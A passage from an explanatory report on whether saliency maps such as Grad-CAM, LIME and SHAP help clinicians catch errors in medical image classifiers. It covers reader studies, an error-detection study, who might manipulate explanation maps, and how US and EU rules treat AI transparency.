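|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | no | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, the maps recovered 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A useful effect is still possible, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave more than a third of the loss. The apparent benefit of 1.5 points with the standard model is also small compared with the uncertainty in the two figures used to calculate it.

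For the pneumonia bias, the team used a network trained to predict age. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of its maps, which highlights bone outside the lungs. The map is implausible but faithful, and such maps are supposed to warn clinicians. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in that patient, who didn't have it. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased, so training might help.

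The paper, as quoted by Miliard in *JAMA research*, concludes that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models". But diagnostic accuracy is a rather indirect measure of recognition, because a clinician can distrust a score and still get the diagnosis wrong.

The maps in this trial were not forged. A forged map that highlighted the lungs would presumably give clinicians even less reason for doubt, but how much it would change their decisions is unknown.

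### Does a plausible map mean a correct prediction?

Clinicians might do better if plausible maps tended to accompany correct predictions. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) checked this without human readers in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on ChestX-ray14, a dataset from the NIH Clinical Center, and tested them on new films from that center, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each map, they divided the share of credit inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers, so a map that spreads its credit evenly scores 1.

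The table gives this score's AUROCs for separating correct positive findings from false ones in one of the networks, DenseNet-121. The LIME and SHAP figures come from smaller samples of up to 500 films per site.

| Score | NIH | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the Grad-CAM map | 0.484 | 0.618 |
| Concentration of the LIME map | 0.496 | 0.600 |
| Concentration of the SHAP map | 0.454 | 0.556 |
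| Network's own confidence | 0.646 | 0.685 |

At the NIH, a reader who trusted findings more when the map stayed on the chest would have done no better than chance. At Stanford, LIME's figure was 0.411, so its more concentrated maps accompanied errors slightly more often. In Hanoi, the maps gave some indication of which findings were correct, but less than the network's confidence did. There, 56.6% of the network's positive findings were false. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated Grad-CAM maps reduced it only to 50.3%.

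Adding the maps to the model's confidence also did little to improve error detection. Chapagai and colleagues combined the two in an error detector calibrated on NIH films, and including the Grad-CAM score never raised the detector's AUROC by more than about 0.01. For DenseNet-121 on the Hanoi data, it made the detector slightly worse.

This is a crude measure of plausibility. It can't distinguish a map that highlights the wrong lung from one that highlights the disease, and a radiologist might notice things that the score doesn't reflect.

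### Reader studies with mixed results

Few studies have examined clinicians using LIME or SHAP on images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of these, 20 included Grad-CAM, nine included SHAP and six included LIME.

The study they consider most rigorous randomly assigned 118 people to see explanations from LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation or counterfactual images, which are versions of the original image altered to change the model's prediction. The counterfactuals did better than both kinds of map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, so the result may not apply to radiologists.

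*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) compared SHAP with other explanations in a study of ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians followed the model's advice 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases that it got wrong. The task was to predict whether a patient needed hospital admission, so the result may be only weak evidence about maps of a scan. The paper discusses a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust bad advice.

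In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), one radiologist rated explanations for 60 chest X-rays and mostly gave LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM 0 out of 3, much like the radiologists who scored the mammogram maps. These ratings are opinions of the maps and don't measure how the maps affect diagnosis.

*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) measured physicians' decisions, but with a lung cancer model that didn't use images. Twenty physicians predicted whether patients' cancer would be brought under control, first alone and then with the model's predictions and SHAP explanations. Their sensitivity rose from 0.72 to 0.87 and their accuracy from 0.57 to 0.65. Because the physicians received the predictions and explanations together, SHAP may not have contributed to the improvement.

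The most favourable recent result for heat maps on scans has a similar problem. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once before using the maps, and a highlighted nodule also shows them what the model detected.

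Studies that separate the effect of the map from that of the prediction mostly find that the map adds little. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. When the maps led surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong. In an emergency department that used a COVID-19 classifier with Grad-CAM on real patients, the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses.

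In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2023) found that a heat map improved the reading of suspicious breast lesions by 2.8% when shown with the model's level of certainty. The heat map alone did not help. This fits Chapagai and colleagues' finding that confidence is the better guide to errors, though Jungmann and colleagues' study had only four readers.

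A map should be most useful when the prediction is wrong. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions on mammograms from 92 radiologists. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and wrong 72% of the time when it was incorrect. Diagnostic error did not differ significantly between the experimental groups, although radiologists who had heat maps consulted them often, and often before looking at the suggestion. The researchers had drawn these maps by hand, so flaws in a particular explanation method can't account for the result.

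*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 people, 15% of them medical students. The participants rated heat maps as harder to understand than no explanation (2.73 against 3.24 out of 5). On average across the explanation formats, half of them trusted the false diagnoses, and heat maps led to the most errors. But each format had only one false diagnosis, so an unusually difficult image could explain why heat maps did worst.

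Ud Din and colleagues' totals look more encouraging, with 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions reporting a positive effect. But some studies compared AI plus an explanation with no AI, so they counted the benefit of the prediction as a benefit of the explanation. They rated 31 of the studies in their review as having a high risk of bias, often because very few clinicians took part. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found harm, and the others found no effect or a mixed one. The two that found protection used designs meant to make clinicians weigh the evidence, such as showing them arguments for and against a diagnosis.

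### One patient or many

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanations cannot support decisions about individual patients. A map shows a location but not which feature the model used there, as with the chest tube in CheXNet's example, and clinicians tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used. The explanation method may also have failed on a given film, and the map does not show whether it has. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather developers validated classifiers rigorously on both internal and external data, and they caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

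Babic and colleagues make a related argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). The black box still makes the decision and a second model explains it, so users gain what the paper calls "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

Maps are still useful to developers, because a misleading map leads to some wasted work for them, whereas it might keep a patient from getting the right treatment. Developers can also compare thousands of films and test any suspicion by editing them, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the shoulders.

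*Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) applied LIME to three lung cancer models. The correlations between the models' predictions for the same CT scans were above 0.99, but those between their explanations were below 0.26. The paper concludes that the models relied on completely different parts of the image. A developer would want to follow this up, first by running LIME a second time on each model to see how much of the disagreement comes from LIME itself.

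Maps are partly useful for oversight. A hospital could monitor its maps in bulk and investigate when they change. Chapagai and colleagues found that DenseNet-121's maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. Yet the network's average AUROC rose in Hanoi, from 0.829 to 0.893 on the same findings, so a shift in the maps is a reason to check performance but doesn't show that it has fallen. An outside overseer, unlike an honest developer, may also be relying on maps that somebody else prepared.

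### Who would manipulate an explanation

The supplier has by far the best access, but its motive to manipulate the maps depends on whether anyone bases a purchase or an approval on them. A supplier that would lose a contract if the maps highlighted a hospital marker has a reason to hide it, but may not need a wrapper or a retrained network to do so. It can try several explanation methods and colour scales and ship whichever combination looks best. This involves no secret code, and the people doing it may not consider it dishonest.

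Someone who alters images for money, such as a clinic that bills an insurer for unnecessary treatment, mainly wants to change the prediction. The map matters only if a reviewer will look at it. In that case, the clinic would want Zhang and colleagues' first attack, which changes the prediction but not the map. The clinic has the films first but probably doesn't have the insurer's network, so it would have to tune the changes on a substitute. That method worked only moderately well against the vendor's prototype, and submitting another patient's film would be easier.

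An outside attacker would have to break into the hospital's systems to move the highlights on a map. Anyone with that access could also change diagnoses or lock the whole archive for ransom, so altering the map seems an unlikely choice, except perhaps to hide a changed prediction.

There appears to be no documented case of anyone manipulating an explanation map in patient care. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful manipulation produces a map that looks normal, and few hospitals would have a reason to test it.

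### What US and EU rules ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encourages transparency but does not require attribution maps, and its guidance is not legally binding. In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles for machine-learning devices that advised manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, performance, limitations and, when available, its logic. The FDA recommended similar information for AI-enabled devices in a draft guidance in January 2025. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the agency had cleared or approved used black-box models.

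US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a supplier can't avoid FDA review of an X-ray classifier by adding a heat map.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight, including awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Bergomi and colleagues read the Act as requiring every clinical AI system to explain its reasoning to users, but the text is less specific. A supplier could offer LIME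 or SHAP maps to help meet these duties, though neither article mentions attribution maps. The Act's separate right to an explanation of individual decisions (Article 86) covers a list of uses that doesn't include ordinary diagnostic imaging.

The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

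Regulators still have time to decide what counts as evidence of transparency. If they accepted a plausible map, suppliers would have a motive to produce one by any means. Ud Din and colleagues call the assumption that any explanation improves safety "empirically unsupported" and recommend testing clinicians with deliberately incorrect model outputs. A regulator could ask for such a test of the finished product, comparing clinicians who see only the prediction with clinicians who also see the map.
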